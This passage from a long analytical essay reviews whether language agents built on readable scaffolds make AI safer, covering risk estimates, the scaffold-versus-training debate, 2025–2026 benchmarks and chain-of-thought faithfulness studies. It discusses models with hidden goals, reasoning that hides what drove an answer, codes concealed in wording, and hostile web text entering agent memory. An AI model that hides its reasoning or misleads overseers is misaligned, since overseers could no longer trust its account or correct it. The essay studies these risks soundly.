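Multiplied together, the reductions divide the risk by 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 on the strong reading and by a little over 5 on the modest one. The paper's summary, a drop of about tenfold, falls between the two.

Almost all of the change comes from propositions 1 and 3. The paper gives proposition 1 a lower probability because a person can state the agent's goal in words, along with limits such as "Do not harm humans". It gives proposition 3 a lower probability because people, or AI systems less capable than an AGI, could read the agent's plans and disable it before it gained much power. On the strong reading, the risk rises from 0.05% to 0.5% if one of these reductions fails, and to about 5% if both fail.

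Both could easily fail together, since a model that misrepresented its plans would be harder to align and harder to catch. If there is a one in ten chance that the written plans mislead overseers so badly that Carlsmith's original figures apply, the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1%. A fairly small doubt about the written plans therefore raises the estimated risk about twentyfold, which is a good reason not to rely on the 0.05% figure.

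The revised probabilities also mix how safe language agents are with how likely developers are to use them, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini state. They expect wide use because these agents plan better than rival designs, are easier to instruct, appeal to customers who want explanations, and will attract investment because they are safer. But suppose that language agents carried no risk and every other kind of AGI kept Carlsmith's 10%. To bring the total risk down to 0.05%, the chance that developers build AGI in some other way could be no more than 0.5%. For the more modest figure of 1.9%, that chance could be no more than 19%.

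These limits would loosen if language agents helped people to control other kinds of AI, or if Carlsmith had already allowed for some readable designs. But his second proposition concerns *some* AGI systems, so a minority of dangerous ones could be enough to satisfy it. The authors also concede that language agents may do badly at tasks that need practical skill or trial and error, in which case developers would invest more in reinforcement learning. They suggest adding trained modules for narrow tasks. Their concession is hard to reconcile with near-certainty about what developers will build. The modest reading is easier to defend, but it still depends heavily on a forecast about the industry.

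### If the model has goals of its own

The philosophers imagine a language agent built on a future model, "GPT-10", that has unexpectedly developed its own goals. If asked to organise a Valentine's Day party, the model might write a plan that secretly serves those goals instead.

The philosophers give two reasons to think this is less worrying than it sounds. First, the model does not know that its answers drive an agent, or how the agent works, so it has no incentive to mislead and would not know which answers to give if it had one. Second, its weights do not change while the agent runs, so to pursue a long-term plan it would have to leave itself notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

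In discussion with readers, they illustrated the point with a model like GPT-4, which answers prompts from hundreds of thousands of users and keeps no memory of them. Occasionally, a prompt comes from a language agent. To exploit that agent, the model would have to recognize that the prompt came from an agent able to act in the world, plan how to manipulate it, and store the plan where the model could find it later but people could not.

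Some of the prompts in Smallville, such as those that request an importance score for a sentence, could fairly be said to give the model no sign that it was part of an agent. Auto-GPT, which the paper also counts as a language agent, always gave such a sign, because its standard prompt told the model to choose commands. One reader pointed out that a prompt's contents can also reveal the agent. If the prompt lists several attempted solutions and explains why each failed, and they are the ones the model would have tried first, a capable model could infer that it is running in a loop.

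The assumption is false for the agents of 2025 and 2026. Coding agents commonly give the model information about its tools and the results of its actions, and developers train models on tasks of this kind. Models have also learned from text that describes how agents work. Agents also prompt models often. The programmer Ronacher (2026) describes systems in which a program takes tasks from a queue, hands them to a coding agent and checks whether the work is finished when the agent stops. If it isn't, the program may send another message or start a new session with altered context. He quotes a developer, Boris Cherny, who says he no longer prompts Claude himself but writes loops that do.

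The assumption that weights stay fixed has held up better. In 2025 and 2026, companies generally still ran agents on a fixed version of a model, so a deployed agent carried what it learned from one session to the next mainly in stored text. But companies kept training new versions, increasingly on agent tasks. Fixed weights prevent a model from acquiring a new goal during the job, but it may already have acquired one in training.

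Such a goal may not need secret notes, either. The same reader suggested that a model could work out the same plan afresh at every call if the prompts were similar enough. If training had left the campsite agent's network with a preference for sites owned by one company, that preference would affect the search, the comparison and the final list without the agent ever storing the words "favour this company". An overseer who finds nothing suspicious in memory therefore has weaker evidence than the philosophers supposed, though this doesn't show that models have hidden goals.

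Another reader thought that training on human ratings already prepares a model to act as an agent, which would reintroduce goal misgeneralisation. Kirk-Giannini replied that a model trained to behave as an agent and then left to operate on its own isn't a language agent in the paper's sense. He argued that the paper only needs to show that some ways of building language agents are safer, even if others aren't. The reader accepted this as a claim about one design, but answered that the paper's probabilities also depend on developers choosing that design, and he expected trained agents to be more useful or more profitable. Kirk-Giannini's reply therefore defends the argument about architecture but weakens the probability calculation.

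The paper proposes three fallbacks. Developers could keep GPT-4 as the reasoning part and improve the agent's memory and tools, instead of switching to a more powerful model. Alternatively, GPT-4 could check a stronger model's plans for danger, or the agent could act only if ten instances agreed. The first would have addressed the problem most directly, but developers moved on to stronger models. The other two resemble Herd's independent review and share its weakness, that similar models may make the same mistakes.

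### Strategy, novelty and attacks on the model

A commenter on the version that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted on the Alignment Forum raised several questions the paper had left open. He first asked how good such agents would be at strategy. A person can draw on beliefs and desires that exist only as connections in the brain, but he thought a language agent could use only written ones. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that, on one theory of the mind, human beliefs are sentence-like too, and that a program could attach probabilities to stored beliefs.

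The answer doesn't resolve a dilemma. The model's weights also contain a great deal of unwritten knowledge about people and the world, and an agent's plans draw on it at every step. This knowledge makes the agent better at strategy than its files alone would suggest, but it also makes the files an incomplete record of what the agent relies on.

The commenter also asked what happens when the world changes and the model lacks a concept it needs. He thought it would be too slow to wait for people to invent the concept and write about it before updating the model. The authors replied that new concepts arise slowly enough for updates to keep pace, and that new facts are the harder problem, which web access might solve. The journal version considers a more extreme case, in which a language agent mining the seabed, out of contact with its owners, discovers an unknown and intelligent form of life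 that the mining harms. The authors accept that the agent might carry on mining, but argue that a person might too, and that the agent would still write down its reasons. However, if the agent is out of contact, nobody can read those reasons in time to stop it, unless the scaffold contains an automatic monitor that can recognise the problem.

The commenter also raised security, which Christiano had considered when he developed his scheme for training models on the combined work of many model calls. He worried about attacks on the underlying model and proposed demanding defences, but the commenter found no similar discussion in the paper. The authors agreed that information security matters, but thought it mattered equally for agents trained by reinforcement learning. This seems to answer a different question, because Christiano's worry included inputs that cause a model to misbehave. An agent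 that reads web pages and saves summaries of them in its memory is exposed to such inputs. A hostile sentence on a campsite's web page could end up among the agent's beliefs. Readable memory has the advantage that a person who checks it might notice the sentence.

Finally, the commenter asked how the world would get from successful language agents to lasting safety. The authors suggested that one possible outcome was a conflict between people with language agents on one side and the successors of systems such as MuZero, GPT-4 and Gato on the other. This scenario is surprisingly grim for a paper that puts the risk as low as 0.05%, and it assumes that somebody will have built powerful agents of the other kind.

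### Easier to align, easier to misuse

Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, accepts that language agents are easier to align, but argues that an agent that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a user who wants to do harm. He sees a general conflict between reducing the risk of misalignment and reducing the risk of misuse. He lists possible benefits of well-aligned systems, such as better cancer detection and new productivity tools, alongside harms such as cyberattacks, wider surveillance and advanced biological weapons.

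Kirk-Giannini's *Is Alignment Unsafe?* interprets Yum as arguing that progress on alignment would probably make the world less safe overall. Kirk-Giannini agrees that misuse is a serious risk and that there may be difficult trade-offs, but he objects to how Yum weighs them. He argues that better surveillance and better cancer detection will mostly arrive whether or not anyone solves alignment, so neither should count for or against it. The comparison should instead consider how much an alignment method changes the probability of each outcome, relative to a world in which AI research continues without that method.

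He also points out that Yum's list of harms omits a misalignment catastrophe, which language agents are supposed to prevent. Yum describes the results of misalignment as often fairly harmless, with examples such as a mistranslated name and a virtual assistant that gives an unhelpful answer about where to find cheese. Kirk-Giannini replies that people who fear a catastrophe are worried about agents that competently pursue the wrong goal, and that a bad translation is little evidence about such agents.

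Kirk-Giannini is right about the comparison, though he doesn't estimate how much easier alignment would increase misuse. If language agents cut the risk of a misalignment catastrophe from 10% to 1.9%, as in the paper's figures, they would make existential catastrophe less likely overall unless they raised the risk from misuse by more than about eight percentage points. If they cut it only from 10% to 9%, because developers mostly build something else or because the written plans are unreliable, a one-point increase in misuse risk would cancel the benefit.

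## Whether agents would go on being built from readable steps

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's risk figures depend on a forecast that developers will build their most capable agents from steps written in English. Oliver Habryka disputed a similar forecast in the summer of 2023, in the comments under Christiano's essay. Habryka and Christiano both made predictions specific enough that later events could prove them wrong.

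### The 2023 exchange

Habryka replied that Christiano's definition of language-model agents, with parts that each solve an understandable task, hardly described the agents people were using. Auto-GPT divided its tasks that way, but it didn't work. He distinguished careful prompting, which can get a model to reason better, from factored cognition, in which one process hands a smaller problem to another and uses the answer. He had been looking for a task on which factored cognition beat a good prompt, and had found none that wasn't contrived.

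He also doubted that language models got their abilities by copying human steps of thought. When he programmed with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, it usually wrote a solution in one go, faster than he could have typed it and in a way that seemed alien to him.

Habryka thought the fastest way to get working agents was to train them end to end in complicated environments, some of them like games, so that they learned to plan over long periods. These agents would still contain a language model, but he saw no reason to assume they would divide up their work in ways people could follow. He expected written reasoning to become less faithful as models improved, and something equivalent inside the network to replace it. He thought training on human ratings already encouraged this, because it favoured short replies and so pushed models to plan internally. He considered end-to-end training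 one of the worst ways for AI to develop, since nobody could easily audit or align the result. His best guess, though he wasn't very confident, was that end-to-end training would make a big difference to performance, and he suggested a bet.

Christiano agreed that elaborate agents had added little so far. But chain of thought, simple division of tasks and the use of tools made for people already mattered, and he thought that if the trend continued, more elaborate designs would soon matter too. Models that "think for a while" do much better, he pointed out, and they seemed to have learned this almost entirely by copying how people reason on paper. He guessed that end-to-end optimisation would improve agents only marginally, probably by less than training on human ratings had. He also offered three predictions that others could check:

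- The gap between a model's immediate answers and its answers with chain of thought, tools or decomposition would continue to grow.
- There was a 50% chance that dividing a task among calls that don't see the wider context would obviously help, by about as much as chain of thought does.
- Models trained end to end by reinforcement learning would continue to reason in steps that at least look understandable, break tasks into understandable pieces and use tools through interfaces made for people.

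The third prediction separates two questions that the rest of the exchange treats as one. Even if developers trained agents end to end, as Habryka expected, the agents might still write their reasoning in words.

Another commenter expected that once an agent could compete economically in many fields, companies would be under enormous pressure to improve it, and nothing would oblige them to keep it readable. Somebody could run an optimisation process on top of the agent and train the model on the results, which would destroy its interpretability advantage.

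### Voyager, a scaffold that helped

When Habryka asked for an example, another participant cited *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game with no set goal in which players gather materials and make tools. *Voyager* connects GPT-4 to the game through program code without changing the model's weights.

In each round, the scaffold gives GPT-4 a description of the player's belongings, surroundings and past successes and failures. GPT-4 proposes the next task, then writes a short program to carry it out. The scaffold runs the program and returns any messages from the game, such as an error because no "acacia axe" exists. A separate call to GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete. If it is, the scaffold saves the program in a library under a written description, and later programs can use it. After four failed attempts, the agent moves on to another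 task.

Within 160 rounds, Voyager collected 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents that Wang and colleagues tested. It made its first wooden tool after 6 rounds on average, compared with 92 for a version of Auto-GPT adapted to the game. It was the only agent to make a diamond tool, which it did in one run out of three.

The participant was most interested in the ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what it contributes. With tasks in random order, Voyager found 93% fewer items. Without the call that checks whether a task is complete, it found 73% fewer. The participant concluded that better scaffolding makes a difference and that Voyager was unlikely to be the limit. Habryka accepted Voyager as a good example.

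The same experiments also partly support Habryka. The agent found less than a fifth as many items when GPT-3.5 wrote the programs instead of GPT-4, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the most important parts of the scaffold. The agent also did worse with a hand-designed order of tasks than with the order GPT-4 chose as it went along. Voyager therefore showed that decomposition can help a great deal, but also that a model may decompose a task better than a programmer.

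The experiments also did not compare scaffolding with end-to-end training, which was the main point in dispute. Wang and colleagues left out agents that learn to play from screen pixels, because Voyager used a programming interface and did not have to interpret images or control movement directly.

The participant who raised Voyager granted that training could produce a better agent. But training is expensive, and developers can get some of the same benefit by using more computation each time the agent runs. For many tasks, he thought, someone would build a passable scaffold before anyone trained a good agent. Habryka wondered whether this only reflected access, since people outside OpenAI could not freely retrain GPT-4 and so wrote scaffolds. If OpenAI wanted a good agent, he guessed, it would do a lot of reinforcement learning and then add a simpler scaffold that contributed little to performance.

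### How developers came to train their agents

Auto-GPT did not become the basis for much. Even Christiano thought it had caught on before it worked in practice. In Wang and colleagues' Minecraft experiments, an adapted version failed all twelve attempts at unfamiliar tasks, and it succeeded in only four of twelve when given Voyager's library.

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. According to the company's announcement, it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to use its chain of thought better, for example by correcting mistakes and trying another approach when the first one failed. On the 2024 exams of a hard American mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of the problems in a single attempt, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. GPT-4o could also write out its steps, so the improvement came largely from training the model to reason well at length.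 The first version of o1 had no tools and no scaffold that divided up its work.

Herd looked back on his 2023 predictions at the end of that year. He concluded that written reasoning had needed this kind of training, and gave two other reasons for the slow progress of agents. Agents had been surprisingly bad at reading the code behind web pages, and developers had spent their time working around the failures until models could look at the page as an image. Companies had also been more enthusiastic about better models than about better agents. He could see that changing, and still thought that agents built on language models were likely to be the first transformative and dangerous AGIs. But he was no longer sure that such agents had changed alignment research, because fewer people than he would have liked were working on problems specific to agents.

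Another early advocate was more worried. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* appeared 20 months after its author had argued that language models were a potentially safe path to human-level AI. That argument rested partly on the idea that a model that imitates people has little incentive to go far beyond them. But reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving problems, so human ability is no longer a natural stopping point. The author also stopped trusting the chain of thought.

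Training on tasks that require tools only began to work in late 2024, with OpenAI's o3. Deep Research, which OpenAI released on 2 February 2025, is the clearest example of what Habryka had predicted. Given a question, it browses the web for up to half an hour and writes a report with citations. OpenAI says it trained a version of o3 end to end on difficult browsing and reasoning tasks. The training covered searching, clicking, scrolling, reading files and running Python. Some tasks had answers that software could check, and for more open-ended ones another model graded the result against a list of criteria. This training taught the agent to plan a search and to change course when it found something unexpected.

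Auto-GPT could have attempted the same job, but a programmer had decided in advance that it would write a plan, criticise it and then issue one command. Nobody wrote such a sequence for Deep Research. If OpenAI had trained it to compile lists of campsites, the grader would have scored the finished list, and the agent would have learned from the scores whether to plan first.

The table gives the division of labour in several of these systems, based on the developers' own descriptions.

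| System | What the developer trained for the purpose | What ordinary code still did |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-GPT (March 2023) | Nothing; it used GPT-4 as supplied | Kept the goals and memories, fixed the format of each step, ran the commands and the loop |
| o1 (September 2024) | Long chains of thought on hard problems | Passed the question in and the answer out |
| Operator (January 2025), an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser | Reading screenshots and choosing clicks and keystrokes | Took the screenshots, carried out the clicks, ran a separate monitor that could pause the task |
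| Deep Research (February 2025) | Whole research tasks with a browser and Python | Supplied the tools and displayed progress |
| Codex (May 2025), an OpenAI coding agent that reused the older model's name | Real programming tasks, including running tests repeatedly until they pass | Supplied an isolated copy of the project, a terminal and a file of instructions |

Developers continued in this direction in 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra that September and described it in *GPT-6 Astra* as the world's best computer-use model.

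"End to end" can mean different things. In a forum discussion after the first reasoning models appeared, one defender of scripted agents separated training a chain of thought from training the outer loop that organises a long job. He accepted that developers would do the first but was unsure the second would help, because a programmer can write down roughly how people tackle complex tasks. Deep Research is partial evidence against him, since its training covered entire runs of searching and reading. But he was right that some scripting would survive. The programs that Ronacher describes, which restart a coding agent until its work is done, are ordinary scaffolds around a trained agent. A programmer now decides when the agent starts and stops, and leaves most of the steps in between to the model.

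### How much scaffolds still add

Programming has the longest record. SWE-bench is a collection of real problem reports from open-source software projects, and an agent solves one by changing the project's code so that its tests pass. In 2024 a team at Princeton designed a set of commands for viewing, searching and editing files. On a subset of 300 problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% with these commands and 11% with only a standard command line.

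In January 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a deliberately simple scaffold with a prompt, a command line and a tool for editing files. The model decided what to do next. With it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 problems, when the best published result was 45%. With the same scaffold, an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% and the older Claude 3 Opus solved 22%, so the improvement from 22% to 49% came from the models.

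In July 2025 the Princeton group and its collaborators released mini-SWE-agent, a simpler version of their own design, with about 100 lines of code for the agent and no tool except the command line. With Claude Sonnet 4, it solved about 65% of the Verified problems. Anthropic reported about 73% for the same model with the editing tool added. Better tools thus still added several percentage points, about as many as in 2024, but by then the model could solve most of the problems with only the command line. The problems and their solutions are public, so newer models may have been trained on some of them. That would inflate the models' scores, but it wouldn't easily explain why the scaffolds could become so simple.

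The results from ARC-AGI-3 seem at first to suggest the opposite. In this benchmark, an agent plays small games without instructions and has to work out the rules by acting. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* in September 2026. It reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one scaffold, or "harness" as ARC Prize calls it, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with another, at a cost of $19,000.

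According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between calls, and when the record gets too long, it compacts it so that the model can reuse its earlier work. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 percentage points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning effort. On cases solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast.

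OpenAI had found something similar with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings in its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) are again retained reasoning and compaction. With both on, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness.

These results show that a scaffold can still make a very large difference, but TNW's headline gives it too much of the credit. Sol had scored 7.8% in the Standard harness. Replacing Sol with Astra raised the score by about 55 points, and changing the harness then raised it by another 37. Many reports combined the two effects by comparing Astra's 99.9% directly with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW acknowledged that its own launch coverage had done the same.

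The Provider Adapter mainly stops the model from forgetting what it has already worked out. Unlike the scaffolds of 2023, it does not split a game into subgoals, keep a list of tasks or tell the model to criticise its plan. Elaborate scaffolds have fared less well on the same benchmark. One of the winning entries described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) reached its best score with all its extra machinery turned off. This is a single entry, and its author warned that tests on the public games did not reliably predict the official score, but the result fits the pattern in programming.

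The Provider Adapter works better and costs less than the Standard harness, but it gives an outside overseer a less complete record. In the Standard harness, anything that Astra remembers has to be in its notes, much as in Auto-GPT. The Provider Adapter preserves what ARC Prize calls "opaque reasoning state", which the people running the test pass back to the model without being able to read it. This state may consist largely of ordinary written reasoning that OpenAI withholds from customers, in which case OpenAI could read it.

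Some systems have also gone back to dividing work among several calls. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a model divides the work, as in Voyager. The lead model splits up a question and gives the parts to other instances, each of which sees only its own part. On the company's internal test, this system outperformed a single instance of the lead model by 90%. Anthropic also reported that such systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and that the number of tokens used accounted for 80% of the variation in performance on a public test of browsing. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from doing more work rather than from dividing it up.

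### The forecasts scored

| Forecast from 2023 | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Habryka: decomposing tasks by hand adds little | Mixed. Voyager was a clear exception, but programmers' fixed steps became less useful as models improved. |
| Habryka: end-to-end training is the fastest route to working agents | Right |
| Habryka: developers will add a simple scaffold that matters little | Mixed. The scaffolds are simple, but the choice between two of them was worth 37 points on ARC-AGI-3. |
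| Habryka: reasoning inside the network will take over from chain of thought | Wrong so far |
| Habryka: trained agents will be hard to audit | Mixed |
| Christiano: the gap between immediate answers and reasoning or tool use will grow | Mostly right |
| Christiano: end-to-end optimisation will add little | Wrong |
| Christiano: a 50% chance that decomposition with hidden context helps as much as chain of thought | Mixed. It helps with research questions, at a high cost in tokens. |
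| Christiano: trained models will still reason in steps that look understandable | Mostly right |
| The participant who cited Voyager: scaffolds will often do a job passably before trained agents do it well | Right |
| Herd: agents will fill the internet within a year | Wrong about the timing |
| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini: developers will mostly build language agents | Mixed. Nearly all agents combine a language model with a scaffold, but the leading ones also learn from whole tasks. |
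| Cotton-Barratt: real systems will combine scaffolding with fine-tuning | Right |

Christiano was most clearly wrong about how much models would gain from training. He based his argument on models that had learned to reason in writing by copying people, and for those models it was a good argument. But people write down little of their reasoning, as Herd noted, so there was a lot of room for improvement. The gains o1 made in mathematics were already too large for Christiano to have called them marginal.

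His forecast that the gap between immediate answers and written reasoning would grow held up for hard mathematics and long jobs. Astra's 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none" is a possible counterexample, since more reasoning could add at most 3.3 points. However, an agent in a game acts many times and sees the result of each action, and the Provider Adapter keeps the record, so even at that setting Astra was not giving a single immediate answer.

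Habryka correctly predicted which route developers would take. Training models worked very well, and the companies able to do it preferred it. But they spent enormous sums on training, and no one spent a comparable amount on the search for readable scaffolds that Cotton-Barratt had suggested, so nobody knows how far scaffolds alone could have gone with the same investment.

Habryka's forecast about auditing is the hardest of his forecasts to score. He expected that agents would learn to plan through training, and that the planning would then happen inside the network, where no one could read it. Agents did learn to plan through training, but their planning has mostly stayed readable. An overseer of a trained agent usually has pages of reasoning to read, much more than Habryka's account would suggest. Whether that reasoning can be trusted is a separate question, and training can affect that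 too.

### Trained agents that still write in words

Habryka expected developers to train agents end to end and so lose the readable reasoning. Christiano expected the reasoning to stay readable, mainly because he thought end-to-end training would not help much. In fact, training helped a great deal, and the agents it produced still write out much of their reasoning in words. Neither man made this outcome central to his forecast. Christiano's third prediction came closest, but he did not connect it with the possibility that reinforcement learning would become the main source of progress.

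One likely reason for this outcome is the starting point of training. MuZero began with random numbers and no language, whereas developers of reasoning models begin with a network that has already learned to write from human text. Writing also helps the network work through problems, so a model that uses it well solves more of them and earns more reward, which reinforces the habit. But an outcome reward depends only on the result, so the writing need not remain ordinary English. ARC Prize observed that Astra represented the rules of unfamiliar games as compact logical statements and developed its own shorthand. A patient reader might be able to learn such a notation, but could no longer rely on English alone to follow the agent's thoughts.

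The shift to trained agents also changed where a plan is kept. In BabyAGI, the code took the next task from a list, so a user who deleted a task could be sure that the program would not send it to the model. A trained agent usually writes its plan in its chain of thought or in a file of notes that it decides to keep. The user's request is still text that anyone can read and change, but the program often contains no list of subgoals that it must follow. A person can read that the agent intends to compare three campsites and then save the cheapest, but no code makes it do so, and the written plan is useful to an overseer only if the network actually relies on it.

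## Whether the written reasoning is the reasoning that produced the answer

In August 2022 Tamera Lanham asked for tests of whether a model's written steps are authentic. Less than a year later she led a study at Anthropic that proposed some, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). It used an existing definition, by which reasoning is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Nobody can apply this definition directly, because nobody can read the process inside the network. Researchers therefore look for signs that the written reasoning differs from that process.

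One way to test this is to add something to the prompt that pushes the model towards a particular answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it. Suppose the user of the campsite agent adds that his cousin owns Beck Farm. If the agent then switches to Beck Farm but its reasoning discusses only prices and distances, the reasoning has left out what changed the decision.

The other way is to keep the prompt and change the reasoning. The researcher replaces "Beck Farm has live music" with "Beck Farm has no music" and lets the agent finish. If the agent still rejects Beck Farm, its decision probably didn't depend on that sentence.

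Both tests can expose a failure, but neither can prove that reasoning is faithful. A model may mention the cousin and still have chosen the site for another reason. An answer may also depend on a sentence in a way no reader would guess, for example through a code hidden in the choice of words.

### Biased prompts and doctored reasoning

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) reports experiments with altered prompts. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023) describes two of them. In one, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt is "A", which draws the model towards "A" on the next question. In the other, the user suggests an answer and asks what the model thinks.

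Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, both models sometimes argued for the answer the prompt favoured without mentioning the bias. The repeated A's had a modest effect, lowering accuracy by 4.7 percentage points according to the figure Radhakrishnan and colleagues quote. But the models still wrote arguments for wrong answers that they would not otherwise have given.

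Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning instead. They used a model with 175 billion weights and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ranging from school science to algebra. For each question they collected 100 chains of thought, averaging four sentences each. They then had the model answer with none of the chain, with only its first sentence, with its first two, and so on.

The researchers showed the model different fractions of the reasoning and measured how often it already gave its final answer. Their score is roughly the proportion of cases in which it did not, averaged over those fractions. A score of 0 would mean that the reasoning never made a difference. On algebra word problems, the score was 0.44, and the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. The easiest science questions scored 0.02. On three of the eight question sets, the reasoning changed the answer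 in fewer than 10% of cases.

In a second experiment, the researchers inserted a mistake into the model's written reasoning and let it continue from there. In one question, 30% of an imaginary population own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model has to find what percentage of the whole population have at least four. The answer is 0.24 × 0.30 = 7.2%. After the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, the model worked out 6%, so it had clearly used the altered text. That was not among the options, and it chose 4.67%. Across the eight sets, the tasks ranked almost exactly as they had in the first experiment.

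Two further checks favoured written reasoning. When Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, accuracy was no higher than with no reasoning, so the benefit did not come merely from extra computing time. Accuracy stayed about the same when another model reworded the reasoning, so the phrasing is unlikely to contain a hidden code.

Their finding about size was less encouraging. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answer of a model with 13 billion weights more often than that of the 175-billion model. They confirmed the pattern with addition problems, whose difficulty they could control. The answer depended less on the working in larger models and on easier sums. This agrees with Christiano's forecast and with his fairly innocent explanation for it, that a model relies on its working when it can't do the problem without it.

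### Splitting a question into separate calls

Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran the study that bears most directly on scaffolds. They compared ordinary chain of thought with two ways of dividing a question into smaller ones. In the first, the model writes and answers the smaller questions in a single call. In the second, program code sends each smaller question to the model in a new call that contains neither the original question nor the other answers, except any earlier result it needs. In a last call, the model receives the original question and all the smaller questions with their answers, then gives the final answer.

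For example, if the question is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, one call returns the year The Shins formed (1996) and another returns the year Paramore formed (2004). If the user has said he thinks the answer is "no", neither call receives that opinion.

The researchers used a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3 and 1,200 questions from four collections.

| Measure | Ordinary chain of thought | Smaller questions in one call | Smaller questions in separate calls |
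|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that change after researchers corrupt a step | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Separate calls did best on both measures of faithfulness. They did not remove the effect of the suggestion, probably because the last call still received it with the original question. Accuracy was about four points lower than with an ordinary chain of thought. Some of the smaller questions also made no sense without the context that the code had withheld.

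The middle column shows that a method can improve one measure of faithfulness and worsen another. Dividing the question within one call made the answer depend much more on the written steps, but it also made the model more open to the user's suggestion. Both results make sense if the suggestion influenced the steps themselves, because the model would then be closely following reasoning that already leaned towards the user's answer. An ordinary chain of thought also made the model more open to the suggestion, which lowered its score by 21.3 points, compared with 16.6 when the model saw worked examples and answered without reasoning.

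This is good evidence for Ought's proposal to divide work among calls that do not share the wider context. It is weaker evidence for Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, since both put the user's overall goal into the prompt for every step, so a biased phrase in the goal would have reached every call. The improvement came from the code withholding context from each call, and a scaffold that stores plans in English but passes everything along would gain little. The trained agents of 2025 and 2026 also lack this protection, because they mostly work through long tasks in one continuous context. Anthropic's research system, in which each instance receives only its own part of the question, is closer to what Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested.

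### The defenders' replies

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini gave two reasons for not worrying much about Turpin's results: nobody would give the model inside a language agent a biased prompt, and GPT-4 gave neither wrong answers nor bad reasoning when they tried similar prompts on it. They did not report how many prompts they tried, so their test shows at most that the effect had become harder to produce.

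Their first reason doesn't account for where an agent's prompts come from. A scaffold fills them with web pages, emails and old notes, and nobody checks these for bias. A campsite's own website may well describe it as the quietest in Yorkshire. If the scaffold copies that sentence into the next prompt, the sentence works much like a user's suggestion.

A more searching reply came in a 2024 forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. It argues that the experiments test something narrower than their conclusions suggest, namely whether the answer depends on the written reasoning alone:

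question → reasoning → answer

A model can fail this test even if it describes its thinking accurately. If the question is easy, the network may work out the answer immediately, and the same computation may also produce the explanation. Changing the explanation would then not change the answer, even if the explanation was accurate. A model can also pass the test with misleading reasoning, if the visible argument encodes a hidden one that determines the answer.

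The post illustrates this with an imaginary psychology experiment. Someone asks you what language most people in Paris speak. A machine then takes over your voice and makes you say that Paris is in France, where everyone speaks Italian. You get your voice back in time to finish the sentence. If you say "French", you have told the truth, but the experimenter records that your answer did not follow from your reasoning. On this view, larger models did worse in Lanham and colleagues' study because more of the questions were as easy for them as this one is for us. The title of a follow-up study of the size result, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, suggests a similar suspicion.

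This is a strong objection to the tests that alter the reasoning. It applies even when the test inserts a mistake and lets the model write the rest of the chain. If the model noticed the mistake and corrected it in writing, its answer would stay the same, and the test would treat that as evidence that the model hadn't relied on its written reasoning.

The objection is weaker against altered prompts, because there the model writes all of its own reasoning. The post replies that people also leave out many influences on their decisions. That is true, but a person who reliably argued for whatever her employer had just suggested, and never mentioned the suggestion, would be a poor source of information about her own reasons. The post's author later marked its account of Turpin's experiment as confused, though the confusion did not change the overall conclusion.

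*Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek et al., 2025) avoids the Paris problem by leaving the text unchanged and altering the network's weights so that the model unlearns the content of one step. If the answer then changes, the model was using that content. Unlearning certain steps did lead models to argue for a different answer, which confirms that they were using the content of those steps. But people did not find the most influential steps plausible as reasons, so a reader who picks out the sentences that seem decisive may pick the wrong ones.

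The post also compared reading a chain of thought with other ways of studying a network. It argued that researchers would celebrate an instrument that described the work of one internal component in plain English, even if its descriptions were sometimes incomplete. This is a fair point about usefulness, because an overseer looking for signs of danger can use an imperfect source as long as its gaps are not in the places that matter most.

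### Hints and clues in reasoning models

By 2025 developers were training models to reason at length, so the older results no longer described the leading systems. Anthropic repeated the test with altered prompts on these newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Its researchers added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions were not simply a result of keeping the reasoning short.

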